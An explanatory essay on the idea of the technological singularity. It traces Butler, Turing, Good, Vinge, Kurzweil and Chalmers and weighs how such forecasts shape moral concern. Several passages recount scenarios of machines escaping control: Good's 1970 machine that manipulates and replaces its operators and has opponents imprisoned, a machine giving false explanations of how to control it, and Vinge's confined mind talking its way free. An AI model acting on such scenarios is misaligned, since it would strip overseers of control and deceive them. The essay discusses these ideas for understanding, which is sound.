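# The Expectation That AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence, and How the Idea of a Singularity Shapes Ethical Concern About AI

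## What people expect when they expect AI to surpass us

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and humans can no longer predict or control the future. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen, writing that a machine smarter than its designers could design an even smarter one. The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the event in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term with a bestseller in 2005. For a long time people discussed the idea mostly outside universities, in internet forums, popular books and private workshops, as the philosopher David Chalmers observed in *The Singularity* (2010). Leaders of the technology industry now discuss it too. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International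 Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. He published the speech in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (2026).

People who discuss this expectation often confuse whether it is true with how it affects people's moral concern about AI, including which harms they worry about, how much, and how urgently. A forecast can redirect money and laws even if it turns out to be wrong, and people can ignore one that turns out to be right.

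### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that AI will surpass us may mean any of the following:

- Machines will do better than people at some tasks.
- Machines will do better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.
- The passage from below human ability to far above it will be fast.
- People will be unable to predict or control what comes afterwards.

A computer can surpass people at one task and still lack other abilities they have. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In a simplified account from the University of Notre Dame, the machine went through its possible moves, then the opponent's possible replies to each, then its own answers to those replies. It scored about 200 million positions a second and picked the move that led to the best outcome. This procedure did not enable Deep Blue to write a letter or find its way across a room.

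Computers took about 49 years to go from beginner's level at chess to overtaking the best human player. Deep Blue's match win did not make it the stronger player overall, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, by the research group AI Impacts. The best program's Elo rating, a score that rises and falls with a player's results, passed the best human's only in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 stood at 2902 and Kasparov at 2851. Progress was also fairly regular. *Historic trends in chess AI*, also by AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. It found none worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace, and the one notable jump, in 2008, was worth four.

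A weaker player cannot predict a strong chess engine's moves, but anyone can predict that it will win, and anyone can switch it off. According to *Our Deep Blue Moment* in Persuasion, engines changed top-level chess a great deal without ending it. So a machine can be superhuman at one thing for decades without the larger claims about AI surpassing us being true of it. This was harder to see beforehand, because some people had long taken skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence.

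The list of tasks has since grown far past board games. Kahn reports in *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put online 722 AI-written mathematical papers that addressed more than 370 open problems. Clark told his audience that AI systems now outdo the vast majority of the world's software engineers. These are still claims about some tasks, though very broad and valuable ones. People don't agree on how long the list must get before it amounts to "nearly all" tasks, and that disagreement is part of the dispute over whether machines have already surpassed us.

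Machines could surpass humans at nearly everything without progress accelerating. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, describes a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant at X while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt, and eventually passes X. The change may still feel sudden. People are poor at distinguishing levels of ability far below their own, so Sandberg supposes that the impression a machine makes on them grows exponentially with its real ability, as e^(a+bt). Observers then notice almost nothing for years, until machines seem to leap ahead near the human level. If this is right, public surprise is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

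People can also lose control slowly. If a society hands its decisions to machines over fifty years, it might find them as hard to take back as if machines had overtaken it in a week.

### Human-level AI, superintelligence and the explosion

Human-level AI matches people across most intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to spread the term "superintelligence", defines it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in "practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom, explains that without the phrase "many domains", a definition would count a pocket calculator as superintelligent, because computers have long outperformed us in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess.

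Chalmers divides the scale more finely, using "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The difference between the first two levels matters when reading forecasts, because a forecast of when AI will match an average person is not a forecast of when it will surpass the best scientists. These definitions assume that intelligence can be compared across very different systems, which Chalmers grants a sceptic may deny. For his argument, he measures intelligence by behaviour alone and does not require the machine to be conscious, because he thinks a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

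*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009) describes how recursive self-improvement would work. A "seed AI", a machine intelligence advanced enough and easy enough to modify, would design a smarter version of itself. That version would use its extra intelligence to design a better one, and each cycle would take less time than the last. Within weeks or even hours, the result would be far more intelligent than any human. Good called this rapid process an intelligence explosion.

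A loop in which AI helps to improve AI can die out without becoming an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk who believes in the explosion, argues by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers only half of another, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2, so the process dies out after doubling the original gain. If each triggers 1.1, the fiftieth round after the first brings more than a hundred times as much as the first did. Evidence that AI is helping to build AI therefore shows that a loop exists, but not whether each improvement triggers enough others to cause an explosion.

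Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines of human-level ability design ever faster processors for themselves. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work. If the workers run on the computers, they speed up too, so the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and the total time approaches four years. Physics would stop this well short of infinite speed, as Chalmers says, and either explosion could happen without the other. More recently, *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes explosions by what the AI improves. In a software explosion, better programs are enough. The second type also requires AI to improve chip technology, and the third requires it to improve chip production as well, which is slower because it involves building new factories.

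### Three senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has become less precise as it has grown popular. Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature, some of them used by the same author in the same essay. He found that most of the discussion centered on accelerating change, a point beyond which the future can't be predicted, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He treats whether the singularity would be fast or slow as a separate question. He adds that hardly anybody believes in literally infinite progress, so critics who dismiss the singularity because nothing real goes to infinity are rejecting a claim that few people make.

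Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean steady exponential acceleration. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he holds that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade and concludes that a century's worth of progress at the 2001 rate would take only 25 years. He counts the first decade at twice the 2001 rate, the next at four times and the following half-decade at eight times (20 + 40 + 40 = 100). Over a whole century, the same doubling would produce about 20,000 years of progress. Growth remains finite throughout, and Kurzweil says there is no mathematical break. Only people who cannot keep up would see a break, and he expects people to keep up eventually by merging with their machines. He also thinks we can already say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

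For Vinge, the singularity is a limit to prediction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes it as "a point where our models must be discarded", because beings cleverer than us will be making the decisions. Yudkowsky gives the strong form of this argument with an example from chess, in which you would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. But you could be nearly certain who would win without knowing the moves, so the argument seems too strong if it is meant to show total unpredictability. It better supports the claim that we could not foresee how a superior intellect would get what it wanted.

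Good's sense is the self-feeding runaway, and Chalmers takes this as the core meaning of the word.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that the modest versions of these ideas support one another while the strong versions conflict. Extending today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both Vinge, who holds that no such forecast is possible, and Good, whose account implies that progress would outpace the old trend. Each idea can also be true without the others. Technological progress could keep doubling its pace while humans remained the most intelligent beings on the planet and the trend remained a fair guide. People could slowly build a single superhuman machine that was never improved but made choices nobody could foresee. Runaway self-improvement could begin after decades of stagnation, and if the machine's builders understood its aims, they might predict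 the outcome in broad terms.

The executives who announced the singularity in 2026 meant different things by it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that we are now "in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained this as the point where AI can improve itself, which is close to Good's idea. In December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", and *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) defined the term as AI escaping human control and comprehension, which is closer to Vinge's. Clark quoted Vinge but meant science moving too fast for people to follow. The founders of the payments company Stripe dated the singularity to 1 January 2026, and Kahn traces their case to business figures such as a 50 per cent rise in new sign-ups. A surge in new companies is at best evidence of acceleration and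 has no bearing on whether machines will become more intelligent than us or escape our control.

### How an expectation can shape moral concern

Expecting AI to surpass us can create worries that people would not otherwise have. People don't fear losing control of a calculator, because they don't expect it to become more intelligent than they are. Vinge remarked that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This can trouble only readers who think such a machine is possible.

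Expecting AI to surpass us can also change how people rank their worries about it. Someone already concerned about biased decisions and lost jobs may come to see both as secondary once human extinction looks possible within her lifetime, even though she has learned nothing new about bias or jobs. Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction are objecting to this change in priorities.

Vocabulary is a third route, and the easiest to mistake for deeper influence. Clark called his speech "Inside the Event Horizon", a phrase from the physics of black holes, and read Vinge's words to an audience of economists and bankers. But he used the terms with much less of the dread that Vinge attached to them, and spent most of the speech on how countries could share in the benefits of faster science.

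Finally, an expectation can include a date. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky in 1996 expected a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Chalmers, who collected these dates, preferred to say "within centuries" and thought human-level AI unlikely before 2040. The danger may be the same whenever it arrives, but it calls for laws and research now if it is ten years away, whereas nearly every other problem can come first if it is three hundred years away.

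None of these routes determines what a person will conclude. Between July and December, Altman's forecast barely changed, but he publicly gave it a different moral weight. In July he called the singularity "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". In December he said that governments would have to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and that he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong if somebody "pushed the button" on full recursive self-improvement.

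### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Texts record what a writer claimed, when, and whose ideas the writer was using. This is enough to trace a phrase from Vinge to the IMF, but not to tell whether the audience believed the claims.

Polls can measure how many members of the public expect superintelligence, how many fear it, and whether they are mostly the same people. Even if they are, this doesn't show that the expectation causes the fear. The fear may cause the expectation, because frightened people tend to credit what they fear with more power, or something else may cause both. For example, suppose half of a group of 1,000 people follow AI news closely. Among the followers, 80 per cent expect superintelligence and 80 per cent fear AI, while among the rest, 20 per cent do each. Suppose also that within each half, people who expect superintelligence are exactly as likely to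 be afraid as those who do not. Across the whole group, 68 per cent of those who expect superintelligence are afraid, compared with 32 per cent of everyone else, even though the expectation caused none of that gap. Pollsters can account for news habits, age or trust in technology by comparing similar people, but only if they thought to ask about those things.

Framing experiments address this problem directly by giving randomly chosen groups different texts, say one about a coming superintelligence and one about present-day bias, and then asking everyone the same questions. Because the groups are assigned at random, a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce is an effect of the text. But reading an article for a few minutes is a poor substitute for believing something for years, and the effect may fade within days. An alarming text may also influence readers more through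 its tone than through its forecast.

Case histories of companies, campaigns and laws deal with real events but have no comparison group. A historian can establish that an executive invoked the singularity and that a bill followed, and can search letters and drafts for signs that one led to the other. Motives are still unclear, since a chief executive who announces the singularity may be stating a sincere belief, advertising a product, or both. Nor can anyone test whether the bill would have passed without the speech.

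## What Turing, Good and Vinge wrote

People predicted that machines would take over from humans long before anyone had built a computer. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English author Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery and wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argued that human use had done for machines what natural selection does for animals, and that machines were developing far faster than animals.

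Butler expected humans to become to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He gave no date beyond "in the course of ages", and he thought the machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to build and repair them. He nevertheless called on his readers to destroy every machine immediately, and said that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. Part of the letter is a joke (one passage concerns courtship between steam engines), and it is hard to tell how much of the rest he meant. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments posted on the forum LessWrong, lists the letter as the first to treat machine intelligence as an existential risk. That description fits only loosely, because Butler was complaining about dependence on machines and says that people would survive under them and probably be better off.

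By 1951 computers existed. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, told listeners to a BBC radio discussion programme that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". He said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted by lukeprog). Turing thought this would happen quickly, whereas Butler had allowed ages for it. In these passages Turing gives no advice on what to do about it.

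The mathematician John von Neumann came close to two later ideas but did not connect them. In 1949 lectures, which lukeprog also quotes, he argued that automata below a critical size can build only automata simpler than themselves. Above that size, each can build one more complex than itself, and the process "can become explosive". In the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) mentions a conversation with von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human life could not go on as we know it.

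Later writers have relied heavily on that sentence. It has no date, Ulam does not explain it, and it is not clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". It concerns the speed of progress in general. When Vinge quoted it, he remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress and not of superhuman minds. Ulam does not connect it with any fear of machines. The nearest thing to a worry is in the sentence before, where von Neumann wonders whether humanity might lose interest in science.

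### Good's explosion

I. J. Good applied the idea of an explosion to intelligence. He had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two discussed intelligent machines there and became friends over chess. In December 1958 Good gave a lecture at IBM, which the company published the next year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Most of it concerns the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and Good discusses the explosion only on the last page of the text.

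Good imagined a machine costing perhaps $100 million and good enough to design a better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" would clearly occur, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. This could lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He concluded that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not say how to do so.

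Good thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was close to a critical size, so the world might pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many superb ones. In the first paper where he described the intelligence explosion, he therefore also proposed slowing its arrival through more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would "lengthen the transition period" and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, which meant sometime between the early 1970s and the late 1980s.

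Three years later, Good's tone was lighter and his worries were mostly political. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a 1962 book of scientific speculation, he suggested that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow. He defined "explosive" in a note as far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science.

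Good thought the machines would cause overpopulation by curing diseases and unemployment by designing efficient robots, and would have to offer useful political and economic advice to make up for the trouble. He also feared that rival machines might come into conflict, and wanted there eventually to be only one, under United Nations control. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed, the machines would hold a summit conference and decide to merge. "Oracles of the world unite!" he wrote. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

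He admitted that he might be wrong, because there might be a ceiling on machine intelligence. In that case, computers would be merely "fantastically useful" for storing and finding information, and would write uninspired poetry at great speed. He also wondered whether a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, but gave no argument for this.

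### Haste and control in the same paper

The famous version of the idea is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Most of the paper is a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning, because Good expected the first such machine to contain a very large artificial neural network and to learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does.

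Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would thus be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

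Good's argument depends largely on his definition. A machine that outdoes everyone at everything will outdo its own designers at design, so the first step is hard to deny. The definition doesn't settle whether anyone can build such a machine, or whether each better design leads to another. On the first question, Good disagreed with the British computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good accepted that a merely average machine would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that for double the cost one could have an ultraintelligent machine. His step from human-level AI to superintelligence rests on this guess, for which he offers no evidence.

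In 1959 Good had wanted people to give the machines their aims, but his condition about docility relied on the machine to explain how to control it. He did not discuss the problem that people could trust this explanation only if the machine were already under a good deal of control. Otherwise, it might give a false explanation that nobody was clever enough to catch.

Barrat observes that writers who quote the passage nearly always leave out both the opening sentence and the condition. What remains is a prediction with no moral attached. The opening adds an argument for haste, and the condition adds a warning. Vinge quoted the condition in 1993, though not the opening. lukeprog cites a 1974 article by Julius Lukasiewicz that kept both ideas, saying that human survival might depend on building the machine early, or that the machine might take over and make humanity redundant.

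Good started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative. In practice, he doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million.

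Good's units can be used to show how much the machine's expected value depends on the chance that it turns out well. Suppose the machine is worth plus one megakeynes if it turns out well and minus one if it turns out badly, and has probability p of turning out well. Its expected value is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, megakeynes. If p is one half, the expected value is zero, so there is nothing to gain by hurrying. Raising p by a single percentage point adds 0.02 megakeynes, which is twenty million times the budget Good thought realistic. On these figures, almost any work that makes the machine safer is worth its cost.

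If humanity will probably perish without the machine, waiting is dangerous too, and there is again a case for haste. Good asserts something close to that premise in the paper's first sentence but hardly argues for it. Barrat attributes Good's belief to the dangers of the period, such as the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, and to his experience of seeing early computers help to defeat Germany. That plausibly explains why Good believed it, but whether he was right depends on a comparison he never made, between the danger of going without the machine and the danger of building it before anyone knows how to control it.

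Some of Good's other moral worries were about the machines themselves. He asked whether a machine could feel pain, especially one with chemical neurons, and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it became obsolete. He expected people to fear and respect such machines, and perhaps even love them. He knew this might sound fanciful, but it seemed "very real and urgent" to him. He also found it curious that people so seldom discussed an intelligence explosion outside science fiction.

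Good's forecast had become more cautious. He now thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and he said it would transform society "in an unimaginable way". That phrase comes close to what Vinge later meant by a singularity, although Good never used the word.

### Good's change of mind

In 1970 Good wrote that he hoped people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980, and called for an association to consider them. lukeprog quotes his answer to those who proposed switching off a dangerous machine. Good wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men who would not mind losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should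 watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians.

Good also considered what a world without people would be worth. If machines outlived humanity and were not conscious, their complex society would continue with nobody to find it interesting. He gave this "zombie" world a value of zero and preferred it to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery, which he valued below zero. Someone who reasons this way can fear extinction without thinking it the worst possible outcome. By 1982 Good was suggesting that people might build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of philosophy, including those they would need to solve to design an ethical machine. This suggestion has the same weakness as his 1965 proviso, because people would have to trust the machine's answers before they knew how to make it trustworthy.

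Good reversed his view in 1998, when he was 82 and received an award from the IEEE Computer Society. He had to supply a biography, which he wrote in the third person and which nobody read aloud at the ceremony. Barrat later got a copy from Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it Good recalls the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, which he wrote during the Cold War, and says he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

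Barrat calls this a U-turn and says that he had previously grouped Good with the optimists. Good did reverse his view on haste, but he had already written about the danger. He had mentioned extermination in 1959, called the sign uncertain in 1965 and described a machine outwitting its operators in 1970. He seems to have lost the belief that people would be able to act on the danger. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines joining forces under a world government, and now he expected rivalry to defeat any attempt at restraint. The evidence for this change is a few lines in a playful private note, and "suspects" is a cautious verb. They show what Good had come to think but give no new argument for it.

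### Vinge gives the event a name

The novelist Vernor Vinge recalled in a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, that the term "technological singularity" occurred to him on a scientific panel in 1982. He wrote about the idea in a column of about 900 words for the magazine Omni in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column "my first in-print fling at the Singularity".

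In the column he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, and said that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". In the passage that the dictionary reproduces, he worried that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate to an interstellar future, because superhuman minds would arrive first. To set an intelligible story more than a century ahead, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress.

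Ten years later Vinge gave the idea its moral content in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In the abstract he predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He then asks whether people can avoid this and, if not, whether they can guide events so as to survive.

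He saw four ways in which superhuman intelligence could arise:

- Someone builds computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- People become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent themselves.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

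The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. Vinge expected the event between 2005 and 2030 mainly because of this trend. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" has no fixed deadline if people keep repeating it.

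Vinge also described how he might be wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, which would make computers of the day up to ten billion times too weak. Vinge wrote that if the minority was right, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate such complex work. There would be some very powerful machines and a golden age, but progress would end.

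Vinge kept this possibility open. In a 1995 interview, Wired's *Singular Visionary*, he said that if his ideas were true the singularity would happen within 50 years, and that if they weren't, 50 years would probably be enough to show why. This was a looser deadline than the one he had set two years earlier. In 1998 critics questioned him on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change. He reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress less understandable than any before. When asked, in effect, to bet, he ranked a very fast takeoff first and no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of software. The economist Robin Hanson complained that on this account "singularity" meant little more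 than that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about the speed of those changes. The criticism seems fair, because the two claims leave out the date and the runaway, which were the source of much of the alarm in the 1993 paper.

### Competition and the superhuman mind

Vinge believed that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

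A writer named Cade reasoned the same way in a 1966 text that lukeprog quotes. Cade argued that any major nation led by a superior machine would quickly dominate the world, so sooner or later somebody would build one. This is a strong argument against a ban by a single country, because its rivals would gain from its restraint. It is weaker against a ban that all the major powers want and can verify, because then no country can gain from the others' restraint. Vinge mentions the case where all governments are afraid, but gives no separate reason why a ban would fail then.

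Vinge thought the same pressure would work against building safety rules into the machine, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. He expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, and that people competing with one another would choose the more capable and more dangerous model. He also thought physically confining such a machine was impractical, because a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that set it free.

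That fast-thinking prisoner has only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running at a higher speed. Strong superhumanity would be a different kind of mind. A dog's mind running very fast, in his example, would probably not produce a single human insight in a thousand years of doggy living. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that our best guesses about life after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. We can ask what we would do with a million times more time to think, but we have no similar way to imagine being a mind that differs from ours as ours does from a dog's.

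### What Vinge feared besides extinction

Vinge thought physical extinction was possible but perhaps not "the scariest possibility". He asked his audience to think of the different ways people treat animals. He expected a superhuman civilisation to still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, inside devices or as lesser parts of larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like us, yet so devoted to their task that a person like that would be put in a mental hospital today. None would have to be flesh and blood, and they might still be the closest things to humans left. People who worry only about the survival of our species could miss this outcome.

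Vinge was also troubled by his best case, in which people became their own successors and lived as long as they liked. A mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, so an immortal mind would have to keep growing. He wondered what fellow-feeling it could eventually have for the person it once was. If minds could also be copied and merged, the idea of a separate self would no longer apply. He admitted that from one angle his best case looked a lot like his worst. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which is based on the idea of isolated minds that stay the same and communicate slowly.

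Vinge found one moral rule that might still apply in this strange setting, and he credited it to Good. He paraphrased this "Meta-Golden Rule" as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." The attribution rests on Vinge's memory. He recalled hearing the rule in the 1960s but could not find the source, and he used his bibliography to ask readers for help. He said most of his friends did not believe in the rule because it is so hard to say what anyone gains by following it. Following the ordinary Golden Rule can benefit us, since a neighbour we treat well may return the favour. A superintelligence has no such reason to reward people for having been kind to animals or to simpler machines. The rule can stand as a moral demand without this benefit, but it gives us little reason to expect mercy. Vinge said only that if we could follow it, we might learn something about how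 plausible such kindness is in the universe. Butler had made the same comparison as a joke, assuring his readers that machines would be good to us because we are, on the whole, good to our sheep.

Vinge hoped to find a better path to superhuman intelligence in intelligence amplification, his term for using computers to make people more intelligent. He thought this would be much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He proposed, among other things, that chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers, that researchers design art tools that combine human taste with machine skill, and that people treat the internet as a combined human and machine intelligence. The last of these was advancing fastest, and he thought it might bring on the singularity first. Good had also praised close partnerships between people and machines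 in 1965, but as a stage on the way to the ultraintelligent machine.

Vinge preferred amplifying human intelligence, though he did not want AI research to lose any funding. He had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer, but by the end of the paper he was sure only that it might provide more options. One reader of his draft had warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also worried that because humans evolved over millions of years to be hostile to rivals, a machine built from scratch might be gentler than an enhanced person.

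Early in the paper, Vinge complains that Good "captured the essence of the runaway" but did not pursue its "most disturbing consequences", since a machine of that kind would not be anybody's tool. The complaint is fair to the passage Vinge quotes, which presents the ultraintelligent machine as a very useful invention with a condition attached, but it is less fair to Good's work as a whole. Vinge lists only the 1965 paper and the rule he could not trace, and he does not mention what Good wrote about extermination in 1959 or about a scheming machine in 1970. Still, Good wrote only a few sentences at a time about the danger, while Vinge spent most of a paper on what might happen to us.

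### A forecast about the idea itself

Vinge also predicted that as the singularity approached, it would "loom vaster and vaster over human affairs till the notion becomes a commonplace", yet might still come as a great surprise. He thought that radical ideas in general were spreading faster. When he began writing, it had been easy to come up with ideas that would take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months. He conceded that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

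The idea has indeed become common, at least among technology executives and the people they address, such as Clark's audience at the IMF. Vinge counted the faster spread of radical ideas among the symptoms of an approaching singularity, along with the automation of more and more skilled jobs. But the spread of an idea is poor evidence that the event is near, because a vivid idea with gifted writers behind it can become popular either way, as many predictions of the end of the world have.

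## The argument from self-improving machines to danger

Good fitted his case for an intelligence explosion into a few sentences, and Vinge largely took it over from him. Chalmers spelled it out in 2010 as a chain of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong:

- There will be human-level AI before long.
- Human-level AI will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human.
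- AI more intelligent than any human will soon lead to superintelligence.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so his argument does not support claims about a particular year. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. Chalmers does not count every possible reason for failure as a defeater, because the argument's conclusion would then be true whatever happened.

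This argument does not imply that a superintelligence would be dangerous without further premises about what it would want and whether people could stop it.

### Reaching the human level

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, which would be human-level AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic can answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or that part of the mind is not physical and no machine could copy it. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way no machine could reproduce.

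When he wrote this, he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. There is now much more direct evidence. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

Results from ordinary office work are less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent against that standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The models recycled old ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output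 to better work by people.

Whether this finding counts against the first premise depends on which humans AI is compared with. Chalmers asks only for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and an average human would also do badly at Epoch's work. By that standard, the premise is already true or close to it. The finding counts more strongly against the later premises, because a machine that improves AI has to do research, and much of research is choosing good ideas and noticing when one's own work is poor.

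### Going beyond it

Chalmers argues that human-level AI will lead to AI more intelligent than humans if people create it by a method they can extend. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but he points out that getting better at it would not make our children geniuses. Simulating a brain more accurately would only produce a more accurate copy of a person. But with machine learning, developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

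The leading models of 2026 were built with machine learning, a method their developers have kept extending for years, so this now looks like the safest of the three premises. Denying it means holding that human intelligence happens to lie at or near a limit, either on intelligence itself or on what people can build, which would be a strange coincidence. Human skill turned out not to be the limit in chess, and AI has now settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades.

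### How fast the gains would grow

The third premise is the most doubtful. It rests on Good's reasoning that each machine could design a better one until they reach superintelligence. Every step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, forty-nine generations multiply the starting level more than a hundredfold. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting level.

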